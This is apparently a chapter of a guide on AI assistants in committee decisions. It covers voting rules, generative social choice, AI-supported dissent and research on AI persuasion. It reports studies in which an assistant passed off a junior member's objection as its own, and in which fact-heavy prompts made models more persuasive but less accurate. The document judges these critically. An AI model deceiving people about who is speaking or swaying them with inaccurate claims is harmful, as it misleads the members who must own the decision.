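Choosing by the total lets one member's gain make up for another's loss. Moving from Draft 2 to Draft 1 gives Ana, Ben and Chidi seven more points between them and Dora and Emil six fewer, so Draft 1 wins by a point. Choosing by the minimum takes into account only the least satisfied member's rating. A text that everybody rates 4 would then beat one that four members rate 7 and the fifth rates 3, which is a lot for the four to give up.

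The product, or Nash welfare, is a compromise between the total and the minimum. It responds to proportional changes, so one member's fall from 4 to 1 outweighs another's rise from 4 to 7. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3. Using bigger numbers than everyone else doesn't change the winner, because doubling all of Ana's ratings would double every draft's product. However, the product depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, Dora's and Emil's ratings of Draft 1 would be zeros, making its product zero however much the others liked it.

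Pairwise majority uses only the order in which each member ranks the drafts. The Habermas Machine's election works this way, first with predicted rankings and then with members' real ones. When majorities form a circle, preferring draft A to B, B to C and C to A, it applies the Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities between drafts. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority, and a draft wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. In the committee's circular vote on the library lift, this method eliminates saving and leaves the lift and the reading programme tied.

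### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some of this disagreement between rules is unavoidable. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of two or more members, over three or more options, into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of members' rankings and always returns a complete and transitive group ranking. (Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.)
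- If every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the members order A and B.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group follows whatever the others think.

The third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is usually the one to give up. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. The Schulze method, for example, does not satisfy the condition. The lift and the reading programme tie when saving is on the ballot, but the lift wins by three votes to two if somebody withdraws saving. An assistant can therefore change which draft wins by adding or removing one that has no chance of winning.

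The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two drafts, because a majority vote then meets every condition. It also doesn't apply to the total, the minimum or the product, which use ratings, and ratings contain more information than rankings. Under those rules, the order of Drafts 1 and 2 depends only on those two drafts' ratings. But the committee has to assume that Ana's 5 means roughly what Dora's 5 means, and that members won't change their ratings when they see a third draft. Arrow's result is therefore no reason to abandon voting. It's also no reason to let the assistant decide, because the theorem would also apply to any rule the assistant used to rank the drafts from members' rankings.

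### When a false rating pays

Under the product rule, Draft 2 wins and Ana gets a text she rates 5. Suppose she guesses how the others will vote and rates Draft 2 at 1 instead. Its product drops from 1,600 to 320, below Draft 1's 343, so Draft 1 wins and she gets a text she rates 7. She has to give Draft 2 the lowest rating, because a 2 would leave it with 640.

The total has the same weakness, as the members' false ratings of the roof options showed. Under the minimum, Ana's false rating of 1 produces a tie. If the committee breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest ratings, Draft 2 still wins, and Ana would need Ben to lie as well to change the result.

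The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that ranking rules can't fully escape this problem. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from members' rankings without using chance, accepts every combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either the same member always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or in at least one situation a member can get a result they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's broader theorem also covers ratings, and it limits how far an assistant can rely on what members tell it.

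With only two drafts, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Ana's false rating works because the product rewards exaggeration. The committee could avoid this by holding a plain vote, although Draft 1 would then win. The theorem also allows rules that use chance, and rules for questions on which members' preferences have a known shape. The most useful case for a committee is choosing an amount. Suppose the members would set aside £0, £500, £1,000, £1,500 and £3,000 to hire a room for the Friday club. The average is £1,200 and the median is £1,000. If the member who wants £3,000 asks for £10,000, the average rises to £2,600, but the median stays at £1,000. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, members who only want a result close to their preferred amount can't gain by misreporting it when the group uses the median. This guarantee doesn't cover choosing the draft with the highest median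 rating.

Members can exaggerate effectively only if they know roughly how the others will vote, so it helps to hide the ratings until all five members have submitted them. But Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on members not knowing each other's votes, and five people who have just argued for an hour can guess much of how the others will vote. The assistant could also ask members to explain every rating of 1 in a sentence. If Ana gave a 1 to a plan she had called workable twenty minutes earlier, she would have to explain why she can't accept it.

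### A draft that decides nothing

Suppose the assistant adds Draft 3: "The committee values the youth centre and will keep its opening hours under review." Nobody objects, and all five members rate it 5. Its total is 25, its minimum is 5 and its product is 3,125, so it beats both other drafts on all three measures. But it doesn't set a timetable for the centre or save the committee any money.

Pairwise majority avoids this result by choosing Draft 1, which Ana, Ben and Chidi each prefer to both alternatives. But Dora and Emil find Draft 1 unacceptable.

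An assistant may already tend to write something like Draft 3. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the usual way of training a model on people's comparisons, when idealised, ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Borda scoring rewards broad acceptability, and critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

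In the committee's ratings, Drafts 1 and 3 both have a Borda score of 0.6 if a tie between two drafts counts as half a vote for each. If the assistant then adds a reworded copy of Draft 2, the score of Draft 3, the empty text, rises to 0.67 and it wins. No member has changed their mind, but Draft 3 is now compared with one more weak draft.

The best remedy is probably to change what members rate. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to rate how well a statement captured their own view. An empty statement is less likely to score well on that question than on whether participants agree with it. The researchers also built a filter for texts that take no position, after a model in their early tests wrote sentences about abortion being a sensitive and controversial topic. A committee can ask, "How satisfied would you be with what happens next if we adopted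 this?" Members might then rate Draft 3 at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 12 and a product of 72.

The committee can also refuse to put a draft to the vote unless it names an action, a date and a cost. Postponement is sometimes the right decision, so it should be a separate option, worded as "no change to opening hours until March" and listed with the cost of waiting. Members who prefer it can then vote for it openly.

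### Giving a minority a limited veto

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* criticises the Habermas Machine for using the Schulze method, which can let a slight majority override everyone else. The system uses it partly because extra copies of a draft don't split its vote. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate vote splitting with a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters divide evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices.

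But a voting rule that protects against copies can choose an offensive draft even when nearly all the drafts are neutral. In an example from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the Schulze method chooses the insulting one.

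The paper proposes the proportional veto core instead. A group that makes up a share *s* of the members can block a draft if they all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 1 − *s* of the drafts on offer. Dora and Emil are 40% of the committee, so they need alternatives that make up more than 60% of the drafts. With three drafts on offer, they both prefer Drafts 2 and 3 to Draft 1. Those two are 67% of the drafts, so Dora and Emil can block Draft 1. With only Drafts 1 and 2 on offer, they can't block Draft 1, because Draft 2 is only half of the drafts.

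The core removes the most divisive draft here but keeps the empty one, so the committee still needs a rule against empty drafts. The core also depends heavily on who writes the drafts. If the assistant produced six versions of Draft 1 and one of Draft 2, Dora and Emil couldn't block any of the six. The paper acknowledges that members must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. In its experiments, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups would have blocked, but ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences.

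A small committee can get the same protection without predictions. The assistant writes six drafts, and the five members take turns, in random order, striking one out. If each member strikes out the draft they like least of those left, the remaining draft is always in the core. Any member who wants a decision can also use their turn to strike out an empty draft. The procedure suits a choice of wording better than a decision on spending, because one member can eliminate a plan that the other four support.

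Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, go further and apply fairness while the text is being written. They object that a vote on finished drafts lets the drafting model control the agenda, since members can choose only among the compromises it produced. Their system builds a statement a word or part of a word at a time. A simulation of each member scores the possible continuations by how likely that member would be to write them, and the system searches for the text that makes the lowest member's score as high as possible. In their tests, the worst-served member did better than under other methods, including the Habermas Machine. However, the scores came from models, and we can't be sure that Dora would sign a sentence just because a simulation of her would be likely to write it.

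### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees doesn't always need to agree on a single text. If the council asks the committee what its members think about Friday opening, one statement will either report only the majority's view or resemble Draft 3. Two statements could describe both views accurately.

Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice because a language model generates the options as well as helping to choose among them. The model answers two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, it predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it receives a set of people and a number *r*, and tries to write the statement whose *r*th-highest rating among them is as high as possible. If *r* equals the size of the set, the model has to raise the rating of the least satisfied person as far as it can. If *r* is smaller, it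 can write for a like-minded group of *r* people and ignore the rest.

To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the procedure requests a statement that appeals as strongly as possible to *n*/*k* of them. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the *n*/*k* people who like it most, and repeats the process with everyone else. Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means people can be assigned to the statements in groups of nearly equal size so that no set of at least *n*/*k* people all rate their assigned statement below some level θ but would all rate the same other statement at θ or higher. The other statement can be any possible text, including one that nobody has written.

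For the grants committee, a list of two statements would probably contain one for Ana, Ben and Chidi and another for Dora and Emil. But the guarantee wouldn't protect Dora and Emil, because *n*/*k* is 2.5 and there are only two of them. The committee would have to allow at least three statements for the guarantee to protect a minority of two.

The amount of space each view gets also matters. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) consider nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody but suggest an even split, so their stricter condition gives nine-tenths of the words to the nine. Under this condition, each member of the grants committee would control 20 words of a 100-word report. Dora and Emil would have 40 between them, compared with about ten if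 space were allotted by how much each member had spoken.

Fish and colleagues tested their procedure on abortion policy with GPT-4o. They collected long written answers from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked 100 new people to rate them. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A single prompt asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The procedure had a clearer advantage in the size of the largest group with a shared complaint, which was five people, compared with nine for the single prompt. A violation would have required a group of 20.

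The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues showed how it weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, the procedure guarantees only that no large enough group misses out by more than two points. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible one, a group has to be twice as large to be guaranteed representation. Their improved system beat simpler methods on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings in those tests.

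The centre has to be either open or shut on Fridays, so a list of statements can't replace a decision. But the assistant can still improve the shortlist by writing at least one draft for each group of like-minded members, so the committee won't have to choose among five versions of Ana's plan.

### Predicted votes and real votes

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings on a seven-point scale and found an average error of 0.93 points. When a person had rated two statements differently, the model put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. But a five-member committee's vote depends on five such predictions. If the errors were independent, the model would get all five members' preferences between two drafts right about 51% of the time. It would get the winner right in 98% of unanimous votes but in only 74% of three-to-two votes, which are the disputes that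 most need a vote.

The committee's assistant would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Participants in Fish and colleagues' study spent a median of 26 minutes explaining their views and also rated example statements, four of which the model could see. The example statements took distinct positions, whereas two drafts of a committee's text may differ by only a clause, and the model made mistakes more often when the true ratings were close together.

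Some models give each answer a single score, the same for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that such a model can score answer B above answer A even though every person in its training data preferred A. The model uses the same few parameters to fit many comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may get one comparison wrong. The researchers constructed this extreme case, but it means that even unanimous support in the data doesn't guarantee a draft the higher score.

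Fish and colleagues recommend a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and the group adopts the model's list only if the votes on participants' statements reveal no large subgroup that the list neglects. This takes some organising with thousands of participants, but five people can read five short statements in a few minutes.

### Social choice as a guide to training

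AI developers have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they train one model on the judgements of many people who disagree. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide this training. The usual method treats people's judgements as noisy readings of a single correct answer, so it combines conflicting views by a rule that nobody has openly chosen. To choose a rule deliberately, developers would have to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Conitzer and colleagues expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and easier for the public to accept.

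One proposal is to have a jury rank each set of possible answers, combine the rankings with a stated rule, and train the model on the result. Another is to predict how a representative sample of people would rate each answer and simulate a vote, much as the Habermas Machine does for a small group.

Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis but shown that the problem is harder to fix. The link between ordinary training and the Borda score confirms that developers are already using a voting rule, whether they meant to or not. But the failure of unanimity shows that a rule can lose its good properties when a model approximates it. Developers also judge a system by its final answers, and further training can magnify small differences in score until the model nearly always gives the majority's favourite.

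*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also surveys methods that avoid a single score. One of them, a maximal lottery, picks an answer at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average. In the committee's library vote, the lift would have a three-in-five chance, and the reading programme and saving would each have a one-in-five chance. This makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question many times, since different conversations can reflect different views. But a committee decides once, and a random draw would be hard to explain to the residents who lost.

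These arguments concern how developers train a general-purpose model, which a committee can't change. The committee can still state its own rule explicitly, so that it doesn't inherit whichever rule the training applied.

### Whether strong feelings should count for more

Suppose three members rate one plan at 5 and another at 4, while the other two rate the first at 1 and the second at 7. The first plan wins a majority vote by three to two, although its supporters only slightly prefer it and its opponents strongly prefer the second. The first plan's ratings total 17 and the second's total 26. Many people would think the majority ought to give way here, but a rule based only on rankings can't take into account how strongly members prefer one plan to the other.

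*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains why a model trained on simple comparisons has the same limitation. If each person compares two answers once, an even split could mean that nobody minds which answer wins, or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to tell these cases apart. How long people take to choose also gives some indication of how strongly they feel, though the timing of Dora's replies might only reflect how slowly she types.

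The case against counting intensity is that members' ratings may not be comparable, and that members can exaggerate them. Some people give a 7 to anything they like, while others rarely give one. Adding up ratings gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale, and after a few meetings everyone may learn to do so.

A sensible compromise is to use ratings to decide when to discuss further and rankings to choose the draft. If a narrow majority mildly prefers a draft that two members rate at 1, the assistant reports this, and the committee spends ten more minutes looking for an amendment before it votes. A member who exaggerates a rating then gains only ten more minutes of discussion. The compromise doesn't help a minority that feels strongly and still loses the vote, so the committee may also want the limited veto for decisions that are hard to reverse.

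### Who should choose the rule

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. The committee's result is nearly as sensitive to the choice of rule, since Draft 1 wins under two of the four rules and Draft 2 wins under the other two. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the ratings is in effect picking the draft, whether that is Ana or an assistant choosing "the fairest method."

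The committee should therefore choose its rule before it sees any drafts, and preferably before it knows what the item is. Its standing rules already allow it to decide questions of procedure like this one by ordinary majority vote. Under the draft mandate, the assistant can't turn ratings into a decision until the committee has voted on a rule.

Members may reasonably want different rules for different jobs. Pairwise majority is familiar and suits ordinary spending decisions, on which a majority is entitled to act. A statement issued in all five members' names should satisfy its least happy signatory, so the highest minimum suits it better, provided the committee has already excluded empty drafts. The median works well for a single sum of money. The product has attractive mathematical properties, but few members could check it in their heads, which is a drawback when the losing members have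 to trust the count.

The assistant can explain these options and run each one on old decisions, so that members see what they would be agreeing to. It shouldn't recommend a rule on the night of a contested vote. After the vote, it can add to the minutes whether another rule would have produced a different winner. If the same two members keep losing only because of the rule, the minutes will show this when the committee next reviews its standing orders.

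## Supporting dissent and voicing an opinion

A voting rule can protect a minority only if its members are willing to disagree openly. Suppose Emil works for the town, and Ana is also the manager who writes his annual review. He thinks closing the youth centre on Fridays would be a mistake. But when the assistant asks, "Emil, what do you think of the plan?", he says it sounds sensible.

Emil could have had a turn whenever he wanted one. What stopped him was the thought of his next review. Roughly, he gains from giving his honest view only if

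*q* × *v* > *r* × *c*,

where *q* is the chance that his objection changes the decision, *v* is how much he cares about it, *r* is the chance that Ana holds it against him, and *c* is what that would cost him. An invitation to speak changes none of these. It can even leave him worse off, because he can no longer stay silent and the minutes now record his support. Social psychologists call this compliance, which means agreeing in public while disagreeing in private.

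An assistant that wants to do more than invite him has four options.

| What the assistant does | Example | Possible benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a counterargument of its own | "What would the Friday club do during the closure?" | Emil isn't the first to disagree | It objects to good plans as readily as bad ones |
| Passes on a member's view anonymously | It posts Emil's objection without his name | His point reaches the group | Others ignore it or guess who sent it |
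| Speaks for absent people | It describes how a 15-year-old might see the closure | The group considers a view that no member holds | It invents what those people want |
| States its own opinion | "I would keep the centre open on Fridays" | The group gets an outside judgement | It sways the people who must answer for the decision |

### Three seniors and a junior

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested counterarguments and anonymous relaying with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four. Each group had three seniors and one junior, assigned at random. The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices, while the junior's favoured bold ones. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

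Each group of four spent 20 minutes in a text chat choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. It made one decision without an AI and the other with one of two assistants built on GPT-4o. Both assistants posted after every eight messages. One looked for a position that at least two members shared and challenged it with a gentle question. The other did the same but also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors couldn't tell the junior's objections from the AI's.

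| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 7) | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
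| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised, and some participants described a more fluid atmosphere. One junior said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". Relaying, by contrast, significantly lowered juniors' sense of safety, satisfaction and feeling of influence, while seniors' ratings hardly moved. Juniors typed more when they had the private channel, but the increase was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and they sent no more messages.

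Lee and colleagues attribute the result to how the seniors treated the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior loses nothing when seniors ignore the AI's own question, but when they ignore a message it relayed for him, he watches them dismiss his view and can't step in to defend it. Relaying was supposed to reduce *r*, the chance of retaliation, but it seems to have reduced *q* as well. The channel also made more work for juniors, who had to follow the discussion, write to the AI separately and wait for its next turn. One complained that the AI had made the idea sound too formal.

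Other evidence supports the claim about discounting. In experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, though this reluctance was weaker when AI agents made up more of the group.

The experiment had only 12 juniors using each assistant. It did not test relaying alone, or a channel that the seniors knew about. Secrecy may have been part of the problem, since telling a junior about a hidden route for dissent suggests that open dissent is dangerous.

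Juniors were happier when the assistant offered counterarguments, but they did not clearly have more say. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and the small rise in juniors' sense of influence could be chance. A committee could install such an assistant and see its survey scores improve while still overruling Emil.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had already reported similar benefits from AI counterarguments in 12 groups. The two papers quote nearly identical remarks from juniors, which suggests that the later one includes the earlier groups, so the earlier result is probably not independent confirmation.

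### Devil's advocates and friction

Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on why this often disappoints. People find it hard to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections tend to be superficial, and constantly playing the opponent strains relations with colleagues. That strain is less of a concern for an AI, which has no friendships to lose. The paper also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions, but only under certain conditions.

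The best evidence that such a system can improve decisions comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three people a hidden profile about three job candidates. After new messages, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It stepped in only if the highest score was above 70. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without exploring other options. The model wasn't given the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't identify the best one.

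Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members preferred the shared version, and some who received private messages disliked not knowing what the AI had told the others.

This looks like a better result than that of Alsobay and colleagues, whose AI facilitator drew out more facts without improving decisions, but the tasks differed. In Alsobay's groups, every member started out favouring the same wrong city, whereas Córdova's participants had information pointing to different candidates, so each group had some real disagreement. Córdova's participants also knew exactly how to score the candidates. The study counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain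 may have come from winning over a last holdout. The experiment also can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same assistant summarised and nudged as well.

Related work trains models to add friction, which *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) defines as prompting people to re-examine their assumptions without hinting at the answer. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, tested the idea in simulated groups, with copies of GPT-4o as the members. In one task, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the group must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, though 4 is a tempting wrong choice.

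Simulated groups scored 0.485 on the stricter of two accuracy measures with an agent trained for friction, and between 0.352 and 0.418 with agents trained by five other methods. When the researchers told the group members to modify the agent's suggestions before acting on them, the friction agent still led, with 0.526 against 0.474 for the next best. Nath and colleagues name trials with people as the next step. Until those happen, the results provide little evidence of how Ana would react to being questioned.

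The examples also show how easily a question can become a hint. In one dialogue, the agent asks twice whether checking the 4 is useful, and the group drops the 4. In another, from the extended version of the paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), the agent prompts the group to consider that an odd-numbered card might have a vowel on the back, which nearly gives away the answer. Such hints do no harm in a puzzle with a known solution. But on the grants committee, an assistant that questions only the plan to close on Fridays is arguing against it, even if it never makes a statement.

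### Honesty about whose view it is

If the assistant posts Emil's objection as its own, it deceives the other members about who is objecting. This matters to them because Emil is a colleague who has a vote and may know something about the Friday club, while an objection from the assistant may be a routine challenge that it would have made to any plan. If Emil then makes the same point aloud, two separate sources will also seem to agree.

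The argument for allowing disguised relaying is that some people can't safely dissent in any other way. Lee and colleagues think it may still be worthwhile in closed organisations that punish dissent severely, and the argument is serious where somebody could lose a job. An ordinary anonymous message would also hide the dissenter's name, so the disguise adds only that nobody learns there is a dissenter. That can matter in a group of five, where colleagues can often guess who wrote an unsigned message.

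A more honest way to protect Emil is to require every member to object. Before a major decision, the assistant asks all five members for the best reason against the leading plan. It then posts the five reasons in random order, without names, in wording that each sender has approved. Everyone knows how the procedure works. Because even Ana has to write an objection, a sharp one no longer marks its writer as a dissenter. Members also know that a person wrote each objection, which may make it harder to ignore. But nobody can tell how many members really object, so the committee still needs a secret ballot. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, although Lee and colleagues recommend letting senders preview and edit what the AI posts.

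### Whether artificial dissent wears out the real kind

Members may stop listening to an assistant that objects to everything. Suppose the committee makes 20 important decisions a year, and two of them rest on a serious mistake. If the assistant challenges all 20, only 10% of its challenges are right, and members can't use them to tell which decisions are bad. If it objects only when it can name a specific gap, it might challenge the two bad decisions and two sound ones, and half of its challenges would be right.

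The larger worry is that members who get used to dismissing the assistant will also dismiss Dora when she makes a similar point. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* describes a hypothetical vicious circle in which too much AI dissent overloads a group, lowers its satisfaction and makes it less willing to keep using the tool. The experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't show what happens over many meetings. In those sessions, AI dissent seems to have encouraged juniors, though it didn't make them feel safer.

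Some seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, because it was built to challenge whatever most people had just said. This made it look contrary for the sake of it. An assistant that challenges a plan should therefore stick to one specific concern until somebody answers it. Lee and colleagues suggest asking members for a short reply or a quick rating before the group closes the matter. For example, if the assistant asks what the Friday club would do during the closure, the committee can record a one-line answer before it votes. The committee should do the same for Dora's questions, so that they don't get less attention than the assistant's.

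### When the minority is wrong

The assistant in Lee and colleagues' experiment challenged any view that two of the four members shared, true or not. If most of the grants committee accepts a sound survey of the roof and only Ben rejects it, an assistant built this way would argue against the survey.

A lone dissenter is often wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each member independently gets it right with probability *p*. If four members disagree with the fifth, the chance that the four are right is

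*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

That is 93% when *p* is 0.7, so an AI that always backed the outnumbered member would usually back the wrong answer.

The calculation assumes that the four members reached their answers independently. If all four took their answer from Ana's finance paper, the chance that they are right falls to 50%. So the assistant has good reason to challenge the four if they all rely on one unchecked figure, and much less reason if they reached the same view from different evidence.

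None of this applies to disputes over aims. In those disputes, the assistant can help an outnumbered member state her case without suggesting that being outnumbered makes it stronger.

### Correcting the majority

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chidi and Emil all believe that the Friday club has 12 regular members, but the attendance register shows 41. The assistant should say so in the shared chat, no matter how many people hold the mistaken belief. It should give the committee the same correction if Dora claims 60, so correcting the others isn't taking her side, though it may feel that way because the fact helps her.

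It makes sense to correct an error when it could change the decision and the assistant can point to a source that members can open. If the assistant is relying only on what it learned in training, it should ask somebody to check before the vote. The correction should also be limited to the fact, since a membership count of 41 doesn't settle whether the club is worth what it costs.

Members need a source so they can check the AI's corrections, because people are poor judges of a model's accuracy. In the persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had made things up.

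### Speaking for people who are absent

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) had an AI speak for missing groups at a real three-day assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. For half an hour, four small groups drafted questions for a panel of experts while the software transcribed their discussion. GPT-4o then invented three people, each with a life story, to represent groups the discussion had overlooked, such as local shop owners or maintenance workers. The students picked one and read what that person might object to, what the discussion had missed, and a question that person might ask.

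The students rated it highly for prompting discussion of missing perspectives, with an average of 6.16 on what was apparently a seven-point scale. The suggested questions got a lower rating, 5.42, because some were too general or repeated the students' own. Most of these questions didn't reach the panel, but at least two groups adopted versions of the shop owner's questions about the cost to small businesses.

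This shows that the method can put a new topic on the agenda, but not that shop owners cared about the topic, because nobody asked any. Students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the study had no comparison group and the students had also spent the day in other discussions. Fulay and Roy warn that models are less accurate about minority views and may caricature them, and that organisations might use invented people as a cheap substitute for inviting real ones. One student made the same point and suggested that the tool just "bring up missing points".

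That suggestion fits the grants committee's draft mandate, which has the assistant ask what absent people want but not speak for them. The assistant has good reason not to invent a teenager called Jade who says the club saved her life, since her story would be more moving than a question.

### How far a conversation with a model shifts opinions

An assistant's own opinion raises a different concern, because models are persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy. In the first two studies, the AI moved people 13.9 points more on a 100-point scale of agreement than a chat about something unrelated did. Champion debaters who had researched the topics moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI.

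The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it persuaded no better than the coached debaters, and it made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Pushing a model to use more facts can also make it less reliable. In an earlier study reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a fact-heavy prompt raised the average shift from 8.3 points to almost 11, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%.

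A committee's assistant may sway members' opinions even if nobody tells it to, because models shift opinions without such instructions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models or chatted about travel instead. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found shifts after spoken conversations even when the model had no instruction to persuade, and Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports shifts after people read ordinary factual summaries of historical events.

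This influence isn't necessarily bad. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction in the polls and in conversations with the models. But only the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers suggest the models' sycophancy as a possible reason. The six models also had very similar effects, so a committee probably can't avoid the influence by switching to another company's product.

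Most of this evidence comes from conversations between one person and one model. On a committee, Ben can answer back and Dora can point out what the assistant left out, which may weaken the effect. But everyone reads the same message, so it may push several members in the same direction. Suppose members' support for Friday closing, out of 100, is 90, 75, 56, 15 and 10, and each votes for it if their support is above 50. The closure passes by three votes to two. If an opinion against it lowered everyone's support by seven points, half the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured, Chidi's support would fall from 56 to 49 and the closure would fail.

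Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help a committee that votes the same evening.

### When the assistant should give its opinion

One could object that committees often invite persuasive experts, and that an assistant with a well-founded view doesn't help them by keeping quiet. Silence may not even remove its influence. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral model that didn't tailor its arguments to each person changed opinions least, but it still pulled like-minded groups towards the middle. An openly stated opinion is at least easier to challenge than a slanted choice of facts or repeated proposals that steer the group.

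Whether the assistant gives its own opinion should depend on the question. If members ask which of two roofing quotes is better value for the same work, an opinion with reasons is useful, and they can check it. If they ask whether the deficit matters more than the Friday club, the assistant should decline to choose and give the best case for each, because the members are the ones who have to answer to the town for that choice.

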